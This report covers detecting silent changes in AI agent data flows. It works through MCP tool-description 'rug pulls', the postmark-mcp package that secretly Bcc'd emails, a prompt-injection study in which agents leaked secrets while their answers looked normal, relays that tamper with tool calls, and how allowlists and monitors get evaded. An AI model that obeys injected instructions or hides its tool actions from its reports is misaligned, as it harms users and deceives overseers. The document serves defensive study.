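# Alerting human operators to silent changes in AI data flows

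## What can change without anyone noticing

Alerting human operators to silent changes in AI data flows involves both computer security and interface design. Many AI systems now read files, query databases, send email and call outside services on a person's behalf, and each of these actions can move data from one computer to another. Settings and code that the person rarely looks at determine where the data goes. When one of them changes, the data can start going somewhere else with no error and no visible difference in the result of the task. The email still arrives, and the summary still reads well. Such a change is a silent event. The operator is the person who should notice it and respond, whether an end user, a developer, an administrator or a security analyst.

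An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. The model cannot send an email or open a file itself. It emits a tool call, a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. Ordinary software runs the tool and returns the result, and the model then either calls another tool or writes its answer. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, the model never receives the code behind a tool that an application supplies, which matters a great deal for silent events. It receives only the tool's definition (a name, a description and an argument list) and, after the call, the result.

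Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put downloads of the protocol's development kits at more than 400 million a month. In the MCP documentation, the application a person uses is the "host", and it connects to one or more "servers", programs that offer tools. This report calls them "tool servers" to distinguish them from mail servers. A tool server can run on the user's machine or on somebody else's.

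### One request, from the user to the mail server

Suppose a user types "email this invoice to the client". The host has already asked each connected tool server for its list of tools. It puts the user's sentence, the conversation so far, the text of the invoice and the tool definitions into one request and sends it to the company that runs the model. The model returns a call to an email tool, with a recipient, a subject and a body as arguments. The host passes the call to the tool server, whose code builds the message and hands it to a mail service, which delivers it to the client's mail server. The tool server then returns a line such as "sent successfully" to the host. The host adds that line to the conversation and sends it all to the model again, and the model writes that the invoice is on its way.

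Data can leave at four points in this sequence, and something different controls the address at each.

| Data goes from | To | What determines the address |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Model provider, at every turn of the loop | The base URL, a setting in the host |
| Host | Tool server, if it runs on another machine | The server's entry in the host's configuration |
| Tool server | Mail service | The tool's program code and its own settings |
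| Mail service | Each recipient's mail server | The recipient fields of the finished message |

The base URL can point to a service other than the model provider. Anthropic's *Connect Claude Code to an LLM gateway* describes how an organisation can run its own proxy between Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and the provider. Such a proxy is an intermediary (also called a router or relay), meaning a service between the agent and the provider that can read and alter traffic.

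A destination is any host, account, address or repository that receives data. The tool call for the invoice contains one destination, the client's email address, which the model may have taken from the user's message, an address book, an old email or conceivably a web page. But the tool call alone does not determine where the invoice goes, because the tool server's code processes the arguments and can fill in recipient fields that none of them mention.

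Some tools run outside the host's systems. When Claude uses Anthropic's own web search, one or more searches start inside Anthropic's infrastructure, and the host receives a record of them only afterwards.

### Three kinds of change

The tool call or the tool definition can differ from what the operator approved. Usually the cause is routine maintenance, such as a developer rewording a description or adding an optional argument for tagging emails. *Tools* (2026), part of the Model Context Protocol specification, allows lists of tools to change over time and provides a message that a tool server can send to announce a change. The message does not describe the change, so the host has to fetch the list again and work out what is different. The same freedom makes an attack possible. In April 2025 the software developer Simon Willison discussed "rug pulls", in which a tool server swaps a tool's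 description after the user has approved it. The model acts on the description, so the new text can direct it to do things the user never agreed to. Willison wrote that some hosts showed users the first description but did not tell them when it changed.

Data can start going to a new destination, either instead of the existing ones or as well as them. An invoice may correctly go to a new address because the client has a new accounts department or the user wants a bookkeeper copied in, but the change may be a problem if someone other than the user added the address.

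The route can also change while the destination stays the same, because the traffic passes through a different intermediary or network path. A company that adopts a gateway changes the route for all its developers at once. According to Anthropic, administrators can distribute the base URL and a credential to every machine through a managed settings file and their own secrets tooling, so developers configure nothing. Every prompt then passes through a machine that did not handle prompts before. This use is legitimate, but an attacker can use the same setting to send prompts through their own relay, a practice researchers have begun to measure. A redirect, in which a server answers a request by pointing to another address, can cause problems even when the setting has not changed. Anthropic warns administrators not to put a gateway behind a redirect, which can drop the body of a request or strip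 out the credential. When Claude Code looks up which models a gateway offers, it treats any redirect as a failure so that the credential cannot leak to the redirect's target.

Anthropic notes that a gateway routes model requests and that other network traffic needs separate configuration. A company that monitors its gateway can therefore see the tool call for the invoice, and the reply, as parts of the conversation, but it can't see the message that the tool server builds and sends. Network equipment on the path to a remote tool server may also see some of the arguments. MCP lets a tool server mark arguments to be copied into the headers of a web request, where load balancers and proxies can read them. Under the specification, developers should not mark passwords, keys or personal data this way.

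### The postmark-mcp package

Postmark is a commercial service for sending email from software. In September 2025, someone published a package called postmark-mcp on npm, the public registry from which JavaScript developers install code. The package was a working tool server that let an AI assistant send email through a Postmark account. Koi, the security company that exposed the package, reported that the publisher had taken the code from Postmark's GitHub repository. The copy still listed as its author a man whom Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* identifies as a Postmark employee. Postmark said it had no involvement with the package and had not published its MCP server on npm before the incident.

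The early versions did only what they claimed to do. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September according to The Hacker News (2025), added one line of code that put an address at giftshop.club in the blind-copy (Bcc) field of outgoing messages. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in an open database of software vulnerabilities, also lists this version as the start of the malicious behaviour.

*Malicious MCP Server on npm postmark-mcp Harvests Emails*, by the security company Snyk, prints the complete code of version 1.0.18 and shows how little of this a user could see. The email tool had no Bcc argument, so nothing in its definition revealed the blind copy. The MCP specification advises hosts to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to prevent data theft, but a host that did so would have shown only a recipient, a subject and a text, all of them correct. The reply to the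 model contained only a success message, a message number, the recipient and the subject, and the server's log had the same details. The version number did not help either, because release 1.0.18 still reported its version to the host as 1.0.0. The intended recipient got an ordinary email, since a blind copy does not show up in the copies that other recipients receive.

The change did leave traces. The added line was in readable code on the user's own disk, at line 231 by Koi's count. Koi, Snyk and Postmark all told users to search their email logs, and Koi and Snyk told them to look specifically for blind copies to giftshop.club. Anyone who already suspected something could have checked the code or the logs, but users had no reason to suspect anything.

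None of these accounts mentions a user who noticed. Koi, which sells software that watches packages for changes in behaviour, says its "risk engine" flagged version 1.0.16 automatically and its researchers then read the code and found the line. Koi is describing its own product here, and it gives no date for the flag. Its report appeared on 25 September, eight days after the release. By then the publisher had deleted the package from npm without answering Koi's request for an explanation, but this did not remove it from machines where it was already installed.

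Snyk and The Hacker News both report that the package first appeared on npm on 15 September, which leaves a clean period of about two days. That does not fit very well with Koi's account, which presents the case as one of slowly earned trust and says tools can be legitimate for months before they become malicious.

The number of victims is much less certain than the mechanism. Koi's estimate, which it admitted was guesswork, assumed 1,500 downloads a week with perhaps 20% in active use, or about 300 organisations. If each sent 10 to 50 emails a day, the publisher was receiving 3,000 to 15,000 of them daily. Nearly every step of this estimate is weak. The Hacker News gives a total of 1,643 downloads over the package's lifetime, so the weekly figure describes one short burst. A download also doesn't necessarily mean a user. *numeric precision matters*, a 2014 npm post, explains that the counts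 include build servers, robots that fetch every package for analysis, and mirrors, and that dozens of servers around the world copy a new package as soon as it appears. The version numbers of postmark-mcp ran from 1.0.0 to 1.0.18. If the publisher released all nineteen, each averaged fewer than 90 downloads, and automated traffic could account for a large part of that.

Koi gave no basis for the 20% or for its figure for daily emails. Infosecurity Magazine repeated the estimate but started from 15,000 users, a fifth of which is 3,000, not 300. Koi also said the package copied every email, but at least one version did not. In the code that Snyk printed, the Bcc line is in the ordinary email tool but not in the tool that sends messages from templates. The number of affected organisations might be in the hundreds or only a handful, and Koi, Snyk and Postmark did not name any.

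### Normal answers, missing data

In the postmark-mcp case, a person had tampered with the tool, but data can also leave through a tool that works as designed if something causes the model to misuse it. In *Silent Egress*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues at eBay (2026) measured how often the user would see any sign of this. They ran an agent on their own machines and gave it one fixed request, to summarise a web page. They had planted instructions for the model in the page, an attack known as prompt injection, and had placed a secret in the text the model was working with. A separate server they controlled recorded every request it received.

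The agent contacted that server in 423 of 480 runs (88.1%), with 30 runs in each of 16 configurations. In 95% of those 423 runs, the final answer looked like a harmless, normal summary of the page. The agent never contacted the server in a control test with 120 clean pages.

The 88% should not be carried over to other systems. Lan and colleagues describe their set-up as deliberately favourable to the attacker: the secret lay in plain view of the model, the model had only minimal instructions, and nothing cleaned up the page. They used a single small open model, qwen2.5:7b, and looked only at ordinary web requests. They argue that more capable models might do worse, because they follow instructions more reliably, but they tested none. The 423 also counts contacts rather than completed thefts. In half the configurations the data was supposed to go out in pieces, and there the first request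 contained recognisable secret material in only 26% of runs. (The paper's figure for the first three requests is lower still, at 16%, which its own definition of the measure rules out, so those numbers are best left alone.)

The 95% figure is the more durable finding, because an agent's answer and its tool calls are separate outputs and nothing forces the answer to mention the calls. A smaller test in the same paper supports this. When the model was told never to obey instructions from web content, data still got out in 20 of 30 runs. Software that enforced a list of permitted domains when the tool ran stopped every attempt, though the researchers had chosen an attacker's domain that was plainly not on the list.

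In the eBay experiment, the foreign address appeared in the tool call, so a host that displayed its tool calls would have shown the leak. With postmark-mcp, the extra address appeared only in the tool server's code and the mail log, so displaying the tool calls would not have revealed it.

### Hits, misses and false alarms

Psychologists who study detection sort the outcomes of any alarm into four. The alarm can sound when there is something to report (a hit) or stay quiet (a miss). It can sound when there is nothing to report (a false alarm) or, correctly, stay quiet (a correct rejection). For the invoice they look like this:

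| | Operator gets an alert | Operator gets no alert |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's address in the Bcc field | Hit | Miss |
| The bookkeeper's new address | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In the eBay experiment, an alarm based only on the agent's final answers would have scored about 21 hits and about 402 misses. One that checked outgoing traffic for requests to the collecting server would have scored 423 hits and, on the clean pages, 120 correct rejections. Lan and colleagues therefore report a false positive rate of zero and call network traffic a signal with very little noise. As a forecast for a working alarm, that is too generous, because the experimenters knew the attacker's address beforehand, which an operator would not. A working alarm has to use a rule such as "this address is new", which would also flag the bookkeeper's address. Loosening the rule to catch more attackers would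 produce more alerts about legitimate recipients like the bookkeeper. The share of alerts that are real, called the positive predictive value, also depends on how rare attackers are.

A system can also record an event without alerting anyone. Recording an event means storing it where somebody could look it up later. Displaying it means putting it on a screen that somebody may or may not be watching. Alerting means directing it to a particular person at a particular moment to get their attention, though they may still fail to act. In the postmark-mcp case, the email logs recorded the extra recipient, but no host displayed it because no host had received that information. The first public alert was Koi's report, and users who missed it and kept the package installed continued to send copies of their email to giftshop.club.

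## Detecting that something has changed

Software can report a change only if it has a baseline, an earlier state that was recorded and approved, to compare with. Baselines are easiest to keep for tool definitions, because each definition is a short text that the host receives in full. Destinations are harder because ordinary work produces new ones all the time. Routes are harder still because the host can observe only the first part of the path.

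### Fingerprinting a tool definition

A host can check tool definitions for changes with a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short string of fixed length. With a modern function such as SHA-256, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to produce two texts with the same string. Accepting a tool only while the hash of its definition matches the approved hash is called pinning.

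1. The host puts the definition into a standard form.
2. It computes the hash of that form.
3. When the operator approves the tool, the host stores the hash with the approval, together with the full text and the address of the tool server.
4. Each time it loads the definition again, the host repeats the first two steps.
5. It compares the new hash with the stored one. If they differ, it records a change and can hold the tool back until someone has looked.

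The standard form prevents many pointless alerts. Servers send tool definitions as JSON, a text format in which the order of named fields and the spaces between them don't affect the meaning, so the same definition can arrive as two different strings. The standard form sorts the fields and removes the spaces, which gives both strings the same hash. Some harmless changes still alter the hash because JSON treats lists as ordered. For example, if a server lists the required arguments as "subject, to" instead of "to, subject", the hash changes but the tool doesn't. The hash also has to cover the descriptions of individual arguments, because the model reads them along with the tool's description.

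Suppose an operator has approved this definition:

```json
{
  "name": "send_email",
  "description": "Send an email to one recipient.",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "to": { "type": "string" },
      "subject": { "type": "string" },
      "body": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["to", "subject", "body"]
  }
}
```

The developer then adds an optional copy recipient, and on the next load the hashes do not match. A hash can't show what changed, but the host kept the approved text and can compare the two versions field by field:

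| Field | Approved | Now |
|---|---|---|
| `description` | "Send an email to one recipient." | "Send an email, with an optional copy." |
| `inputSchema.properties.cc` | (absent) | Text: "Address that receives a copy" |
| `inputSchema.required` | to, subject, body | to, subject, body |

This is probably routine maintenance, but the same two rows would differ if the new argument's description instructed the model to fill in one particular address every time. The comparison shows only that the tool can now send mail to one more address, and a person or another rule has to determine whether it should.

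A scanner called MCP-Scan already enforces pinning and looks for swapped descriptions, according to *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences for the Model Context Protocol. The survey recommends it mainly for checks before deployment. If it is run only then, it will miss any description that changes later.

### What the protocol leaves to the host

Servers send the protocol's notification of changed tool lists voluntarily, and only to hosts that ask for it. In the version of 28 July 2026, a host has to opt in to each type of change notification, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. Of the types requested, the server sends only those it has declared that it supports, as Model Context Protocol's *Notification Subscriptions* explains. This takes an honest developer little extra work, because updating a tool's description in the official TypeScript kit sends the notification automatically,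 as described in Model Context Protocol's *Notifications*, but a dishonest developer can leave the notification out.

Hosts don't always act on the message either. A user of Cursor, an AI code editor, reports in a feature request on its forum that the command-line version ignores the message during a session and picks up new tools only after a restart.

Two other additions in the July version affect pinning, although they are meant to improve efficiency. Servers should now return their tools in a fixed order, which helps a host that hashes the whole list at once. They must also attach a freshness time to each list, and a host may reuse its stored copy until that time runs out. Reuse leaves no gap in the check, because the model sees the old definition while the host uses the stored copy, and the host compares the new definition when it arrives.

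The protocol leaves the host to keep a baseline, compare definitions against it and decide whether to ask the user again. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to the protocol, states that current hosts do not alert users at all when a definition changes. That is a sweeping claim about many products, but the protocol would allow hosts to behave this way.

The code editor Cursor provides an example of approval without a proper baseline. It reads a project's tool servers from a configuration file, where each entry has a name, a command that starts the server, and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry when it first appeared. *CVE-2025-54136*, a report by Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) for the security company Check Point, shows that Cursor tied the approval to the entry's name alone. Someone with write access to a shared project could add a harmless entry,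 wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace the command. Cursor then ran the replacement without asking every time the colleague opened the project. The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) gives the flaw a severity score of 7.2 out of 10 and quotes Cursor's advisory, which adds that an attacker could also edit the file on the victim's machine.

Check Point reported the problem on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even one added space, now brings up the approval prompt. Cursor apparently compares the exact text rather than a standard form of it. Prompting too often is safer than missing a change, but users now have to respond to prompts even when the edit, such as an extra space between two fields, doesn't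 affect what runs.

### When the definition stays the same

The approved text in Cursor's file is only the command that starts a server, not the definitions that the server later sends or the code that the command runs. A hash of the definitions also misses changes to the code. In the postmark-mcp case, the hidden copy recipient appeared only in the server's code, so every hash of the email tool's definition would have matched. *MCP-38* lists other changes that such a hash would miss, including a malicious update to a library that the server depends on and a server address that moves to a machine that an attacker controls.

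If a server runs on the user's own machine, the host can hash the installed code as well. This would have caught the change in postmark-mcp, but it would also have flagged every other release. The first malicious version was 1.0.16, so if the publisher released every version up to that one, a user who installed each update would have had fifteen harmless alerts first. The host can't hash the code of a server that runs on someone else's machine.

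Nobody seems to have published a measured rate of routine changes to tool definitions, but version numbers give a rough idea of how often the surrounding software changes. LiteLLM is an open-source router that many companies run between their agents and several model providers. In March 2026, someone released malicious versions of it, numbered 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?*). By the beginning of October, it had reached version 1.97.0, according to the software developer Crosley (2026) in *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*. The middle number rose by fifteen in a little over six months, or by one about every two weeks, not counting the smaller releases in between. An alert on every new version would have included the malicious ones among dozens of others.

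Refusing updates doesn't solve the problem, because updates also include fixes. Crosley describes a flaw in LiteLLM that let any logged-in user make the router send its provider credentials to an address the user chose. The developers fixed it in August, but a company that had pinned an older version would have kept the flaw while seeing few or no alerts.

*MCP-38* warns of changes that look harmless one at a time but together turn a tool into something else. If the host replaces the baseline after every approval, it compares each new version only with the last one approved. If it also kept the first approved version, it could show how much the tool has changed in total.

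### New destinations

An allowlist names the destinations that may receive data, and software stops or reports anything else. A first-seen rule records every destination during normal work and reports any that has not appeared before. The allowlist takes more effort because somebody has to keep it up to date, for example by adding a client's new accounts department before an invoice can go there. The first-seen rule builds its own list, but a malicious address that is already receiving data when the recording starts becomes part of the baseline. The rule also usually reports an address only once, so if the operator misses that report, the address is treated as familiar from then on.

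Both rules depend on what counts as a destination. The tool server in the postmark-mcp case sent its messages through Postmark, which any company using the tool would have put on its list, so a rule that checked hosts would not have raised an alert. Checking recipients instead, at the mail service or in its log, would have flagged an address at giftshop.club that was new to each affected organisation. Large storage and code-hosting services pose the same difficulty, because the company's own account and a stranger's account share one host name.

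What a check can detect also depends on where it runs. A check inside the host covers only the tool calls, while one at the network boundary, in a firewall or proxy that all outgoing traffic must pass through, covers every connection, whichever program opened it. Because most of that traffic is encrypted, the boundary check can usually record only the other machine's name or address, the time and the amount of data. It would catch an agent that contacts an unknown server, as in the eBay experiment, but not an extra recipient inside an encrypted message to a known mail service. To catch both, a company needs the boundary check to log which servers are contacted and the service that delivers the message to log its recipients.

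### A changed route

The simplest baseline for a route is the address of the first machine on it. With endpoint pinning, the host stores the approved base URL, and possibly the certificate or key that identifies that machine, and refuses to connect if either changes. This would detect that somebody has redirected an agent to a different relay, but not what an approved relay does with the traffic, because the relay decrypts each request, reads it and opens a second connection. Relays can also form chains. Crosley repeats an example from a study of relays in which a developer's request passes through three of them before reaching the company that runs the model, though the developer configured only the first.

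To tell whether a relay has altered an answer, the host needs something from the model provider that the relay can't forge. *Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026), the study behind Crosley's example, proposes that providers sign their responses. By Crosley's account, the signature would cover the model's identity, the name and arguments of each tool call, the reason the response ended, and a one-time number, chosen by the client, that stops a relay from reusing an old response. The host would verify the signature before running any tool. As of April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered this.

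Signing responses would leave two problems. A signature would not reveal a relay that only copies prompts and passwords, because the response is unchanged. Some honest relays also translate responses between providers' formats, which would break a signature over the original text. *What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that a record of the processing should separate what the provider produced from what the relay changed.

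Attestation instead checks which program the relay is running. Some processors can run a program in an enclave, a sealed area that even the machine's owner can't read or modify, and can issue a signed statement containing a hash of that program. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a router built on this principle. A small program on the user's side requests the statement, compares the hash with the expected one and checks that the encrypted connection ends inside the enclave. It sends the prompt only if both checks pass. The permitted providers and their addresses are part of the hashed program, so the machine's operator can't divert the text elsewhere. The operator still handles accounts and billing, and can observe the size and timing of messages. In the paper's tests, the router added about six milliseconds to a request.

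The design protects prompts as well as answers and needs nothing from the model provider, but the relay's operator has to adopt it. Attestation proves only which program is running. Somebody still has to read the source code to determine whether that program is harmless, so Xie and colleagues kept the trusted part to 851 lines. A legitimate update changes the hash, and the user then faces the same decision as with a changed tool definition.

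All these connections depend on internet routing. Networks announce to their neighbours which blocks of addresses they can deliver to, and the announcements spread from one network to the next. The network where an announcement starts is the block's origin. Monitoring services collect announcements at many points around the world and compare each block's origin with the one on record. If another network starts announcing the block, or a smaller part of it, traffic for those addresses may be going to the wrong place. But monitors can see the same thing when a company changes its internet provider or hires a protection firm to absorb a flood of hostile traffic. Address holders can publish signed records of which networks are allowed to announce their blocks, and these give monitors a better baseline if the holders update them before moving. Checking origins also misses diversions that change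 only the path to the correct origin.

### Routers and relays in practice

Liu and colleagues examined 28 paid routers bought from online shops and 400 free ones from public communities. According to Crosley's account of the full paper, they ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated sandbox and executed every tool call the router returned. They also exposed planted credentials to the routers so they could detect any later use.

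One paid router and eight free ones, or 2.1% of the total, replaced a command or software package in a tool call with one that an attacker controlled. Seventeen routers used planted credentials for Amazon's cloud service, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. Two of the nine altered tool calls only under certain conditions. One altered nothing during its first 50 requests, so a short trial would have recorded a baseline with no tampering.

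The researchers then tested two defences that users can install on their own. One was an allowlist that stopped commands from downloading from unlisted domains or installing unlisted packages. It stopped all 1,000 altered commands and 1.0% of 1,000 harmless ones. Every false alarm involved a mirror (a legitimate copy of a download site) that was missing from the list. When the simulated attacker took the list into account, though, the allowlist failed every time. The other defence screened each tool call for unusual features. It caught 89.0% of straightforward alterations and about half of the evasive ones, and it wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless calls. When Liu and colleagues limited false alarms to 1%, it caught 43.5% of the straightforward alterations and almost none of those that swapped one package for another. All these figures come from artificial data that the researchers generated,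 so results on real traffic could be quite different.

Fu and colleagues tested how four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode) responded to receiving 400 prepared alterations. Without extra defences, the agents stopped none of the alterations. An allowlist and a review by a second model helped, but neither stopped all of them.

By contrast, Wu and colleagues confirmed no malicious additions in their test of 20 relays that offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. They screened 3,332 responses to ordinary requests for code and setup instructions. In the first round, their automatic screen flagged 48 of 1,686 relay responses (2.8%), but two researchers judged every one harmless. The screen also flagged 16 responses that came directly from the official services, with no relay to alter them. Some of these alarms came from a fault that made the screen treat parts of commands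 as package names.

The two studies are less contradictory than they look, because they sampled different services and gave them different work.

| | Liu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Services | 28 paid and 400 free routers, mostly from Chinese-language markets and communities | 20 relays with English interfaces that took cards or PayPal |
| Work | Agent tasks with shell commands, package installations and planted credentials | Separate questions and requests for code, with no planted credentials |
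| Tool calls that came back | Researchers ran them in a sandbox | Researchers recorded them and never ran them |
| Confirmed malicious changes | 9 of 428 routers | 0 of 3,332 responses |

A relay that attacks only when it detects an agent with real tools or a credential worth stealing would probably have behaved normally in the second study. The study's 3,332 responses also came from only 20 relays. If 2.1% of all relays were malicious, a random sample of 20 would contain none about 65% of the time. Neither sample was random, and Wu and colleagues warn against pooling the two rates. Their finding makes it unlikely that most relays of the kind they tested tamper with routine answers, but it can't rule out a few that do so selectively.

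They did find relays that disregarded an explicit instruction. The test requests declared a tool but forbade the model to use it, and in the first round four relays returned 30 calls to that tool, 24 of them from one relay. The official services returned none. The relay may have altered the response, the model behind it may have ignored the setting, or a translation between formats may have gone wrong. Whatever the cause, the host can compare each returned call with the permissions in its own request and reject any that the request did not allow. This check requires no history and no judgement about what looks suspicious.

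Detecting a substituted model is much less certain. Wu and colleagues asked each relay 25 factual and reasoning questions, five times each, and flagged a relay if its accuracy differed enough from the official service's. In a simulation that replaced a quarter of Astra's answers with those of GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model, this method raised a flag only 4% of the time.

Wu and colleagues repeated the test 11 to 18 days later on 35 combinations of relay and model. The test flagged nine both times and 19 neither time, while five lost their flag and two gained one. Three of the five lost flags were based on small differences that could easily fall on either side of the threshold. The researchers did not test the official service against itself in the same way, so they can't say how often a flag would change with no change in the relay.

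One of the new flags was too large to dismiss like that. A relay that charged the official price for Astra had done slightly better than the official service in the first round, but its accuracy was about 25 percentage points lower in the second. According to some of its answers, the 2025 Nobel Prize in Literature had not yet been awarded, while other answers to the same question were correct. This pattern would fit a relay that had begun to send part of its traffic to a model with older knowledge, though the researchers could not identify such a model. A customer who had tested the relay only in the first round would have approved it.

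## Choosing which changes reach a person

Routine maintenance sets off the same checks as an attack, so an operator who received a report of every change would have to find the few that matter among thousands that don't. A more accurate detector helps less than one might expect, because even a very low false alarm rate produces many false alarms when nearly all the traffic is harmless.

### Rare problems and false alarms

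Suppose a company's agents make N tool calls a day, and a share p of them sends data to a wrong destination. A detector flags a share h of the wrong calls (its hit rate) and a share f of the harmless ones (its false alarm rate). Each day it raises N × p × h true alerts and N × (1 − p) × f false ones. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives the positive predictive value (PPV), and N cancels out:

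PPV = (p × h) / (p × h + (1 − p) × f)

This is a form of Bayes' rule, which converts the probability of an alert given a problem into the probability of a problem given an alert. The two can be very far apart. Take a detector with a hit rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 1%, and let it check either every tool call or only the destinations that the company has never used before:

| | Every tool call | First-seen destinations only |
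|---|---|---|
| Items checked per day | 1,000,000 | 200 |
| Wrong ones among them | 10 | 2 |
| True alerts | 9 | 1.8 |
| False alerts | about 10,000 | about 2 |
| Positive predictive value | 0.09% | 48% |

Both columns use the same detector, but problems are more common among first-seen destinations than among all tool calls. Among all tool calls, there is one wrong call for every 99,999 harmless ones. An alert multiplies those odds by h / f, which is 90 here, raising them to about 1 to 1,100. Among first-seen destinations, the odds start at 1 to 99, and the same factor makes them nearly even.

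Improving the hit rate would hardly change the first column, because a detector that caught all ten wrong calls would add only one true alert to the 10,000. To make half its alerts true, the company would have to cut the false alarm rate from 1% to about nine in a million.

Results in practice would be worse than the second column shows, because a first-seen rule misses wrong calls to familiar destinations. New destinations also tend to look more suspicious than old ones, so the detector may flag more of the harmless calls to them. If its false alarm rate on calls to new destinations were 10%, it would raise about 20 false alerts a day, and only 8% of its alerts would be true. That share would still be about ninety times the share for all tool calls.

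*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) describes the base-rate fallacy as a problem for software that looks for break-ins. Its first example is a medical test that is 99% accurate and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the sick. Most people guess a much higher figure because they commit the base-rate fallacy, which is to overlook how rare the disease is.

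Axelsson then imagined a site with a couple of dozen users, whose computers write a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day, each leaving traces in ten records, would account for 20 of those records. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, it would need a false alarm rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. Catching 70% of intrusions instead would lower that share only to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 would lower it to about 2%.

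His traffic figures were assumptions, and he knew of no experiments on how many false alarms a security officer would tolerate. Research on power stations, mills and ships suggested to him that people stop trusting an alarm well before half its alerts are false. He also thought officers would learn to ignore a mostly false alarm even if they had time to investigate every alert. If he was right, the 48% in the example is still uncomfortably low, even though it means fewer than four alerts a day.

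Instead of acting on every alert, operators can wait. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a later paper on the same problem, notes that acting on every signal is expensive and that ignoring the signals makes the detector useless. It proposes rules for how long to wait before responding. Waiting works when an intruder will go on to do other suspicious things, but it suits data flows poorly because the first wrong message may already contain everything worth stealing.

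### Alarm limits in the process industries

Refineries, chemical plants and power stations have the same problem on a larger scale, and one accident shows what too many alarms can lead to. On the morning of 24 July 1994, a severe electrical storm disturbed several units at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. About five hours later, some 20 tonnes of flammable hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. According to *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by the UK's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), liquid kept flowing into a vessel whose outlet valve was shut. Once the vessel was full, the liquid could leave only through the pressure relief system and the flare line, which could not handle it, and a pipe failed.

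HSE found that the number of alarms had made the operators' response less effective and that their displays gave no overview of the process. It also listed poor maintenance, a modification whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The alarm flood was therefore one failure among several, and HSE does not claim in its summary that fewer alarms would have prevented the explosion. HSE also listed that the control system showed the shut valve as open. This is just as relevant to data flows, because filtering alarms can't correct a false or incomplete reading, such as the success message from postmark-mcp.

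The process industries have since written detailed guidance on what deserves an alarm. ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016), usually called ISA-18.2, is an American standard. IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022), or IEC 62682, is the international standard and incorporates changes from ISA-18.2. EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), or EEMUA 191, is the fourth edition of a guide from an association of companies that use industrial equipment. IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), written for the Institution of Chemical Engineers, compiles definitions and targets from the standards and from the previous edition of EEMUA 191.

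Under these definitions, an alarm indicates a problem that the operator must act on. IEC's model also includes an allowable response time, so the operator must be able to act before the consequences occur. A message that requires no action is not an alarm, though it may be useful in a log or on a status display. A tool server's new version number would not be an alarm unless somebody had decided what the operator should do about it.

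A team also needs to justify each alarm in advance. In a process called rationalisation, the team reviews the possible alarms, chooses which to keep and documents the reason for each. For data flows, the team could ask what the operator would do on receiving the alert, how long they would have, and what would happen if they did nothing. The team might keep an alert such as "a tool definition has changed" for a tool that sends email but not for one that converts units.

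The standards then limit how many alarms one operator should receive and how many can be urgent. Energy Institute's *Alarm handling* (2011) compares EEMUA's recommendations with what plants in four groups of industries actually had:

| | Recommended | Actual, by industry |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per day | 144 | 900 to 2,000 |
| Peak alarms in ten minutes | 10 | 180 to 350 |
| Low, medium and high priority | 80%, 15%, 5% | 25%, 40%, 35% |

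The recommended average is one alarm every ten minutes. The IChemE Safety Centre explains that an operator needs about that long to assess a situation, correct it and see the process respond before dealing with the next alarm. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms occur in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. A plant should spend less than 1% of its time in flood.

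These limits are hard but possible to meet. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (Reising and Montgomery, 2005) studied 37 operator consoles in refineries and petrochemical plants and found that about a third met the recommended average during normal operation. EEMUA's *Avoiding the high risk of alarm floods* describes how companies add alarms as they discover new ways for equipment to fail, until the number of alarms itself causes failures. A security team that adds a permanent alert after every incident it reads about risks the same outcome.

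The recommended limit is 144 alerts a day for a console staffed around the clock, so the 10,000 daily alerts from the worked example would fill about 70 consoles. The alerts on first-seen destinations would use less than 3% of one console's limit. But a developer or office worker who uses an agent has other work to do, so their limit must be far below 144. The IChemE Safety Centre warns that its targets suit large plants with central control rooms and that others need to adjust them.

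The analogy is also weak because an attacker, unlike a valve, can choose when to act. An attacker can wait for a busy migration or trigger a flood of harmless alerts to hide a real one. Discarding alerts above the daily quota would help such an attacker, so the company should instead stay within the limit by deciding in advance which events qualify.

### Priorities for data-flow changes

Four properties help rank an event: how sensitive the data is, whether the destination is new, whether the company can undo the transfer, and whether an authorised change explains it. The table below combines the alarm standards' approach with the cases described so far. It doesn't come from any standard, and nobody has tested it.

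| Does an authorised change explain it? | Data | Destination | Can the company undo it? | Priority | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Sensitive | New | No | High | A tool copies invoices to an unknown address |
| No | Sensitive | New | Yes | Medium | A customer list appears in a new storage account that the company controls |
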